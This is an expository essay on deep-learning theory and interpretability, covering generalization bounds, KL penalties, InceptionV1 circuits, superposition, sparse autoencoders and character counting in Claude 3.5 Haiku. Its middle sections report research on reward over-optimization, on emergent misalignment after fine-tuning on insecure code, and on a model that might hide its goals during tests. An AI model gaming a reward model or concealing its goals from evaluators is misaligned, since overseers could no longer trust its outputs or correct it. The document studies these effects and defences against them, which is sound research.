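Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that the textbooks would have needed no rewriting if their authors had paid attention to theory that was already decades old. His main example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the order of the term:

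loss = misfit + Σ γʲ·wⱼ², with γ > 1

With this penalty, the model can represent very complicated curves but uses the higher-order terms only if they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-order polynomial with the penalty did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one, for simple and complicated data and for small and large samples. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, and it makes limiting the model's size unnecessary. He also reproduces double descent with a plain linear model.

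The older theory includes a guarantee that doesn't count parameters at all. Before seeing the data, give every possible model h a prior probability P(h), with more for simpler ones. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of examples and errors lie between 0 and 1. A model that compresses to C bits has a log 1/P(h) of roughly 0.69·C. If a network compresses to 10,000 bits and there are a million examples, its true error is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence, whether it has a thousand parameters or a billion.

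Wilson seems right that none of this is special to neural networks. But a theory can allow for good generalization without explaining why training finds compressible solutions, and he doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood.

Double descent also explains less about language models than its fame suggests. Fitting the data exactly takes roughly as many parameters as there are numbers to fit. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 180 for every parameter, so it had far too few parameters to reach the peak in pretraining. But activation vectors in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, and Smith and colleagues had 4,046 training examples, so a least-squares probe without any penalty would be close to the peak, where error is highest. An L2 penalty flattens the peak, which is a good reason to include one.

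### The KL penalty and reward over-optimization

Preference tuning risks a different kind of overfitting. The reward model, which is trained to score answers, is only a proxy for what people want, and optimizing a language model hard enough for that score will produce bad answers that score well.

The usual precaution is a KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities π have moved from those of a reference model π₀, normally the model before this stage of training:

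KL = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over possible answers y

Training then maximizes the average of reward − β·KL. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the better-scoring answer rises to 88%, with a KL of 0.33. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.995%. The KL penalty pulls behaviour towards the reference model, much as the L2 penalty pulls weights towards zero.

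In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

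They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, which gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d = √KL, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the strength of the penalty). For best-of-n, the gold score is highest at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and at d = 5 the whole gain would be gone while the proxy score was still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted.

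Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, as did training the proxies on more comparisons, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than none. A larger language model gained less from being optimized against a proxy but didn't over-optimize more.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain all of this. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and never fall. Since it did fall, the proxy must also have made systematic errors on unusual answers.

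The KL penalty slowed the model's movement away from its starting point, but it did not improve the gold score at any given KL. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to early stopping, so the penalty is useful mainly when it is unclear when to stop training. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. KL is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement.

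*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods well, though a simple quadratic in d fit about as well.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

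√min(log M, K).

The reasoning treats the answers' scores as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A KL budget of K can't raise the average score by more than σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can't support a larger gain than picking the best of 2M draws, which is about σ√(2·log 2M). The smaller of these two limits applies, so a developer should let K grow with log M. With ten times as many comparisons, K should rise by only about 2.3.

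To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, smaller proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score. Log M without the square root fit almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The experiments chose among or reweighted answers from a fixed model and used no human judges, so they provide little evidence about what happens when reinforcement learning makes a model produce answers the reference model would never write.

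### Keeping a harmful fine-tune narrow

A KL penalty can also limit how far a change in behaviour spreads. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security holes, and the models also gave harmful replies to everyday questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

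One explanation comes from work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues on why narrow misalignment is hard to produce. According to the summary in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), a model's weights have to change less for it to become harmful in general than in one domain, and the general solution is also more stable. A KL penalty suppressed the spread, but the misalignment generalized after even a little further training without the penalty.

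If that is right, the preference for small weights that makes very large models generalize well works against the researcher here, because the broad solution is the simpler one. An L2 penalty on the change in weights would presumably favour that solution, so the researcher has to apply the penalty to behaviour instead.

Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty and several alternatives as defences for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They added λ·KL to the usual loss, computing the KL term on the customer's own training examples. With LoRA this takes little extra memory, because switching off the adapter recovers the reference model. The penalty prevented emergent misalignment, but it also kept models from learning the narrow task, and models trained with it did badly on an invented arithmetic task where the right answers differed from the model's original predictions.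 The λ = 3 example above shows the same trade-off, in which a penalty strong enough to block the unwanted change can also block the wanted one.

The best method overall was to mix into the fine-tuning data ordinary, harmless examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. Kaczér and colleagues left out refusals, which had made the fine-tuned models answer general questions incoherently. Randomly chosen examples had only a mediocre effect.

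In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues judged the KL penalty more favourably. Of the seven methods they compared, a simple penalty beat more sophisticated ones, and just adding alignment data to the training mix wasn't enough. Their result probably differs because they computed the penalty on separate alignment data, which lets a model change freely on the new task while the penalty limits changes to its behaviour elsewhere. They still found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment.

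Emergent misalignment is less settled than these comparisons suggest. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule in search of a better solution. They found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere, which supports the idea that the broad solution is the natural one. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is fragile. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but much of this came from differences in response length. With lengths equalized, the models could again go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores shift substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to grade the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general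 loss of ability. Anyone testing a regularizer against emergent misalignment should therefore also fine-tune on harmless data of the same length and format.

### Bias and variance in a model's mistakes

Alignment researchers have also borrowed the bias–variance formula itself. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that a very capable AI need not pursue any consistent goal, right or wrong. It might instead be a "hot mess", as people often are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. They treat consistent mistakes as bias and inconsistent ones as variance, and define

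error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

In the courses, variance came from training many models on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead ask one model the same question at least 30 times. For example, if a question has four options, each answer can be represented as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The error is the squared distance from the correct answer.

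| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct 90% of the time, one wrong option 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The best model in the table has the highest incoherence because the measure depends on the composition of the errors, not their number. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version based on KL divergence and found similar patterns with squared error.

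Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more its errors came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer-than-usual attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy.

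Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. When answers from o4-mini were averaged, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change, as the formula predicts.

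Hägele and colleagues concluded from this that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. Under the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the results on model size lean the other way, because incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions for Google's Gemma 3 models. It adds that a model that hides its goals during tests would look friendly and merely erratic.

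In a reply, the researchers' side conceded that the word was confusing and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The blog post by Hägele and colleagues now uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its link with longer tasks as their most robust finding. Sohl-Dickstein defended the approach, saying he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems. He also thought that having the model with tiny bias would be a much better position to be in.

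More mistakes of the same kind make a model look more coherent. If the model in the last row of the table chose its wrong option 20% of the time instead of 10%, its incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.8. One commenter on the critical post thought the main result was trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes, but the rise in incoherence on those tasks probably has some other explanation. It might still come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the options look plausible than a short one.

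The finding about long tasks seems solid for these models, but it is a weak basis for forecasting misaligned goals. Bias can be measured only where the right answer is known, and Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they thought the models' training had aimed at the right target. They acknowledge that if the training objective is wrong, bias could dominate as models improve. Reward over-optimization is an example of this kind of error. A model that has learned to write what a faulty reward model scores highly will do so every time, so averaging 32 of its answers won't remove the error.

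## Circuits found in vision models

Part of a lecture in CS231n still covers visualizing what convolutional networks have learned. Starting in 2018, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI went much further and tried to work out what the individual neurons in one image network compute and how the weights between them produce those computations. Much of mechanistic interpretability grew out of this project.

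### Three claims about InceptionV1

The network was InceptionV1, which Google researchers published in 2014. It sorts photos into 1,000 classes, about a hundred of them dog breeds. A neuron in such a network is one filter together with its output at each position in the image. A function called ReLU then replaces negative outputs with zero. If the result is positive, people say the neuron fires.

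Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about networks like this one:

- **Features** are the basic units of a network. Each corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, which can be a single neuron or a weighted combination of several, and people can find out what it responds to.
- **Circuits** are groups of features and the weights that connect them. People can understand these too.
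- **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims speculative and compares them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's third claim, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

### Evidence that a neuron detects curves

The best-studied neurons in InceptionV1 are ten curve detectors in mixed3b, a fairly early layer. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each detects a different orientation. Many researchers doubted that neurons have such simple meanings, so Olah and colleagues collected seven kinds of evidence that these ones detect curves.

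| Evidence | What they did | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature visualization | Adjusted an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible | The result was always a curve |
| Dataset examples | Looked at photos that made the neuron fire strongly or moderately | Strong responses came from curves at the right orientation, moderate ones from imperfect curves |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | The neuron fired only near its own orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners |
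| Joint tuning | Rotated photos that made one neuron fire | That neuron faded out while the next one in the family started firing |
| Implementation | Read the weights that feed into the neuron | The weights amounted to a procedure for detecting curves |
| Use | Checked which later neurons take input from it | These were detectors for circles, spirals and other curved shapes |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights of an artificial version by hand | It responded much like the original |

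Feature visualization uses the same backward pass as training, but computes the derivative of a neuron's output with respect to each pixel. The researcher repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases this output. Everything in the final image is there because it increased the neuron's output, so the method can separate causes from correlations. For example, feature visualization of neuron 379, a curve detector, produces plain curves, even though many of the photos that activate it most show clocks and could lead someone to call it a clock detector.

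An image that excites a neuron as much as possible may reveal little about the neuron's ordinary behaviour, so in *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) also studied weaker responses. Neuron 379 fires on only 11% of image patches, and mostly weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on each. Patches that made the neuron fire strongly were reliably curves, but they were very rare.

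To judge how much the rare cases matter, the researchers multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on 10% of patches and 20 on 0.5% of them. Both groups contribute 0.1 to its average output, although the second is twenty times rarer. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's output.

The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualized what had excited the neuron, they found subtle curves in many of the patches that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. This check isn't fully independent, because the visualization draws each patch using features from the previous layer, many of which detect lines and curves themselves. The drawn curves are better evidence that the neurons detect curves. Some of them made curve neurons fire 24 standard deviations above their average, and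 changing the colour or brightness made little difference. But the detectors aren't very robust, because barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could also shift the response by several standard deviations.

### Reading a circuit from its weights

Most of the input to these neurons comes from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each simple curve detector to each full one. When the two have similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc, so the full detector fires if small pieces of curve lie all along that arc. When they have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. The weights for a detector at another orientation are roughly a rotated copy of these.

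A later circuit detects cars. A neuron in the layer mixed4c takes input from window and wheel detectors, and responds when windows are at the top of its view and wheels are at the bottom. In a simplified version, windows have a weight of +1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half, and wheels have the opposite weights. An upright car scores 1 + 1 = 2. An upside-down car scores −2, which ReLU turns into 0. An image with windows and wheels in both halves also scores 0, so the neuron detects how the parts are arranged, not just whether they are present.

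The network recognizes dog heads using separate pathways, spanning three layers, for heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other. A later neuron combines the pathways and responds to heads facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because a neuron that responded to any mixture of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler.

Claims about circuits are easier to test than general explanations of a network, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In the most demanding test, described in *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the procedure they had inferred from InceptionV1. The network's curve neurons responded to drawn curves roughly as InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the procedure is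 enough to detect curves, but not that it explains everything in the original, which also has many small weights whose role they didn't understand.

The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, even though they say they understood the basics at first glance. Understanding a large network in this much detail would take an impractical amount of work unless most of it could be automated.

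### From images to transformers

After Olah moved to Anthropic, he and others there tried the same approach on language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) presents the InceptionV1 project as the example it follows, but says that transformers need a rather different approach.

Research on language models kept the same aim as the work on vision models, and the same meanings of "feature" and "circuit". Researchers still look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, which are now passages of text instead of photos. Including inputs that activate the feature weakly is just as important for text as it was for photos.

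Feature visualization transferred poorly to language models because it relies on small changes to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and a token such as "river" can't be changed slightly. The gradient gives a direction in which to move the token's vector, but a small step usually leads to a vector that belongs to no token. Replacing it with the nearest real token can undo the improvement. Researchers can search over whole tokens instead, but this is slower and often produces gibberish.

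The rotational symmetry of the curve circuits has no direct counterpart in text either, because a sentence cannot be rotated. A rotated curve is still a curve, so once the researchers understood one detector, they almost understood the other nine.

Attention needed new mathematics. In a convolutional network, fixed weights connect each position to its neighbours. In a transformer, the connections between tokens depend on what the tokens are. Each layer has several attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention operation with their own weights. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head does two separable things. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual-stream vectors of two tokens, the head's attention score from token i to token j is, apart from a scaling factor,

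score = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ,

where W_Q and W_K are the weights that produce queries and keys. If token i attends fully to token j, the head adds

W_O W_V xⱼ

to the residual stream of token i, where W_V produces the value vector and W_O converts it to the output. The product W_QᵀW_K therefore determines where information comes from, and W_OW_V determines what the head copies. A researcher can study the two matrices separately.

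This led to the best-known circuit in language models, the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Maria Kowalska" and later "Maria" again, and that each name is one token. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it, so the vector for "Kowalska" records that "Maria" came before it. At the second "Maria", a head in a later layer attends to the token that came after the first "Maria", which is "Kowalska", and makes it more likely to be predicted next. The circuit needs two layers because a head has no information about which tokens are next to each other until an earlier head has copied it. The circuit also works on random sequences of tokens that weren't in the training data.

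The neurons in the small networks between attention layers, by contrast, were hard to understand. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the models they studied and called the omission a major weakness. The residual stream was no easier to understand. It has no neurons in the usual sense, since rotating its axes and adjusting all the weights to match would not change the model's behavior. Its features can lie in any direction, so researchers need a way to find those directions.

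### Superposition

InceptionV1 also has unreadable neurons. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The car circuit provided a clue to why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds only to cars, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network therefore mixes cars and dogs after it has already separated them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

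Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reproduced it in a very small network. The input x is a list of features, most of which are zero at any one time. The network compresses them into a shorter list h and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′.

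Suppose that there are three features, A, B and C, but h has only two dimensions. The network can place them at 120 degrees to each other:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only A is active, with a value of 1, then h = (1, 0). The dot product of h with each direction is 1 for A and −1/2 for both B and C. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the network recovers the input perfectly. The table shows what happens when more features are active and b is zero.

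| Active features | Before ReLU (A, B, C) | After ReLU | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The network could instead give A and B a dimension each and always guess the average value for C. Which is better depends on how often features are active. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the others. The expected error is 1.5·p²·(1 + p) for the triangle and p·(1 − p) for the network that drops C. At p = 5%, the triangle's error is 0.004 and the other network's is 0.048. At p = 50%, the triangle's error is more than twice the other network's. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3.

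Without ReLU, the triangle wouldn't be worth it. For equally important features, Elhage and colleagues write the loss of a purely linear network roughly as

loss ≈ Σ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of overlap between different features. Dropping C costs 1. The triangle leaves nothing out, but it has six ordered pairs that each cost 1/4, for a total of 1.5. ReLU makes negative overlap free as long as only one feature is active.

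The networks behaved as this reasoning suggests in experiments where they had two dimensions to store five features of different importance. When all features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the others. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Real networks have room for many more features, because a space with n dimensions contains only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

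Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this generalizes to real networks, and they suspect that the neat shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model. The basic trade-off seems more general. Superposition may also help explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a network, since small effects on many overlapping features can add up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that in toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, changing the amount of superposition changed how easy the networks were to fool, and making them easier or harder to fool changed the amount of superposition.

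### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features as overlapping directions, researchers need to recover the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to do this. It has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e), ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ

The first step turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths f. The second rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength. A typical loss function is

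loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ·Σ fᵢ·|dᵢ|.

The first term measures how much the sum differs from the original. The second, called an L1 penalty, encourages the SAE to use few features at a time. It includes the length |dᵢ| because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the sum, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction.

The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose that h = (1, 0) and the SAE has already learned the directions A, B and C. It can describe h as 1·A or, equally accurately, as 2·A + B + C, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the simpler one.

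The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of a feature. If f is the strength the SAE assigns to A, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. When λ is 0.2, f is 0.9 instead of 1. A larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate description. The researcher chooses λ and the number of features, and different choices can give different lists of features.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular in 2023, when researchers used them to find readable features in language models. Linear probes did better than SAEs in Smith and colleagues' test with harmful prompts, but a probe needs labels for the property it should detect. An SAE can find features that nobody had thought to look for.

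Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the five earliest layers of the original image network. None of the ten curve neurons covered certain orientations well, and Gorton found curve features that filled several of these gaps. No single neuron represented these features, so the earlier researchers could not have found them by examining neurons one at a time.

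Gorton also split up a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE divided it mainly into two single-curve features, one for each orientation, and a leftover double-curve feature. To test whether the double-curve feature was real or an SAE error, Gorton trained two more SAEs with larger L1 penalties. The single-curve features became stronger and the double-curve feature became weaker, which suggests that the double-curve feature was an error.

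Gorton calls the paper a very early report, and it gives examples rather than a systematic test. InceptionV1's layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton trained each SAE for the last two layers on a single branch, assuming that features would stay within one, but this turned out to be wrong. In later SAEs trained on all branches of mixed3b together, many features were spread across several branches, and even the most concentrated of them had only about 80% of its weight in the branch known for curves.

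### How a language model counts characters

The closest parallel in a language model to the curve detectors comes from predicting line breaks, a task that doesn't seem visual. To predict where a line ends in a document with limited line length, a model has to compute how many characters the line contains so far, how long the document's lines are, and whether the next word fits. The input contains none of this information explicitly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

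In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. The researchers first drew an attribution graph, a circuit diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are features active on that prompt, which they found with a relative of the SAE, and its arrows show how strongly each feature excites or inhibits others. In this graph, features for the current character count and for the length of the previous line activate features for being close to the limit. Together with features for the planned word "aluminum", these activate a feature that makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

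Ten features represent the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between about 45 and 65, and so on, and the ranges widen as the count rises. This arrangement is very similar to the curve family, where each neuron covers a range of orientations and overlaps with its neighbours. In both cases, a small set of features covers a continuous quantity.

The researchers then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, which researchers call a feature manifold, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features are like markers along the curve, and the model represents counts between them by activating two or three neighbouring features at once.

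A curve is more useful than a straight line here because a model can rotate it. Suppose that the model represented a count of i characters as the point on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees, and a line width of k as the point at 2k degrees. An attention head could rotate one set of points by 10 degrees before taking the dot product. The score would be

cos(2(k − i) − 10), in degrees,

which is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. If the counts lay on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i·k, which has no peak at all. The peak for a plain circle is very broad, though. With 17 characters remaining the score is still 0.91. A curve that twists through more dimensions gives a sharper peak.

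Haiku has attention heads that do something like this. One of them alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the model combines several heads with different offsets to get a precise estimate. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a linear classifier can predict whether a line break comes next with an AUROC of 0.91.

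Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether the model uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions noticeably increased the loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. They produced a kind of optical illusion by inserting "@@" into the ordinary prompt. In listings of code changes, these characters mark a place where counting may need to restart, and some of the counting heads attend to them. The insertion diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Predicting such a strange mistake from the proposed mechanism is quite convincing evidence for the mechanism.

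The study also shows that an accurate probe can mislead. A linear probe predicted the character count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 (where 1 is perfect), although the model doesn't store the count along a single line. The researchers had started with such probes and made little progress until they learned from the features which quantities to look for. But dozens of features seemed related to line breaks, and it wasn't obvious how they differed. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax", meaning that a list of features can be correct and still be much more complicated than necessary.

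The influence went both ways here too. Olah predicted that families of curve features would form a rippled shape in activation space, and Gorton later observed this in InceptionV1. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in Haiku's representation of character counts. They attribute the ripples to packing many distinguishable points into a few dimensions, an explanation that would apply to any network that has to do this.

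### Do different networks learn the same features?

Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between finely detailed and blurry areas, in four well-known image networks and in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. But both are simple features from early layers, and it would be more surprising to find the same complicated features everywhere. Correlations between neurons in different networks don't prove universality either, because a fur detector in one network and a dog detector in another would often fire on the same photos despite being different features.

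Induction heads are the strongest example from language models. After their discovery in two-layer models, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found them in models with up to 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). Nanda later found them in a 70-billion-parameter model and said they occurred in basically every model anyone had checked, according to The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*.

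Other evidence is less favourable to the idea that different networks learn the same circuits. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on problems from group theory, such as combining two permutations. The networks all used the same general method, but which version of it a network learned depended on the training run. This variation would make it harder to compile a catalogue of circuits that applies to every model.

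Results on character counting are also mixed. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the Haiku study on open models. Most of the newer models had a smooth curve for the character count, and in Llama and Gemma a few SAE features captured most of its shape. GPT-2's curve was much less orderly, and its largest version predicted only 19.7% of line breaks correctly. A Pythia model about a quarter of that size got 63.8%, so the difference probably comes from the training data rather than size.

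The information was easiest to read from layers 3 to 18, depending on the model, and never from the first two layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found it in Haiku. T-Tech also reports that the curve turns clockwise in some models and counterclockwise in others. This difference probably means nothing, because the curves were plotted using principal component analysis, which can flip any axis arbitrarily. The study didn't change any activations, so it shows that the open models represent the count but not that they use it in the same way as Haiku.

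Universality seems to hold best for general solutions to common problems. A researcher who understands a circuit in one model has a good idea of what to look for in another, but still has to check whether it is there.

### How readable are the features?

The InceptionV1 researchers themselves found some of the evidence against readable features. Many neurons are polysemantic, and much of neuron 379's output came from patches that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. The interpretation can also depend on the observer. One neuron in the layer after the main curve detectors seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded confusingly at two other angles. After looking at more photos, the researchers decided that it detects the tops of cups and pans.

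Feature visualization has done less well in tests with outsiders. In 2021 Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict which of two photos would activate part of InceptionV1 more strongly, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 82% of the time after seeing feature visualizations of that part, and 92% after seeing ordinary photos that activated it strongly or weakly. The visualizations clearly helped, but the photos helped more, and using real examples is also the simpler method and the one that transferred to language models.

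InceptionV1 may also have been a lucky choice. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran similar tests on nine image networks and found none easier to interpret than InceptionV1, even though some were much larger and more accurate. They tested individual neurons or channels, so SAE features might give better results. Still, their findings are a reason not to assume that networks become easier to interpret as they improve.

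### Circuit work on language models in 2026

InceptionV1 is still only partly understood. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) came out eleven years after Google published the network and concludes that there is more work to do on it as a whole. Language models are thousands of times larger, so this supports Nanda's view that completely reverse engineering one is hopeless.

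Researchers have become better at explaining particular behaviours. They can now do much of this work outside the large companies, because SAEs for several open models are public. T-Tech's study used only open models and tools. Gurnee and colleagues have also shared attribution graphs for line breaking in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

Some newer work studies how circuits form. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026) follows a small transformer as it learns to break text into lines of a fixed width. The curve for the character count appears fairly suddenly, around when the model starts to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the relevant dimensions has no effect early in training, but the effect grows as training continues. This is stronger evidence that the curve matters than finding it in a finished model would be, although the model is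 small and the text is artificial.

Curved representations could also affect how researchers steer models. Adding a fixed vector, as in Nanda's exercise with happy and sad prompts, moves the residual stream in a straight line. If the model represents a quantity on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (1/2, 1/2), which is inside the circle and may not correspond to any value the model normally represents. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a post on LessWrong, describes a toy problem in which Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate the mean and variance of a distribution. They found that the model's estimates lie on curved surfaces. The post argues that steering along such surfaces could remove unwanted behaviour with fewer side effects. That would be useful for alignment, but a quality like honesty, unlike variance, has no obvious scale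 to steer along.

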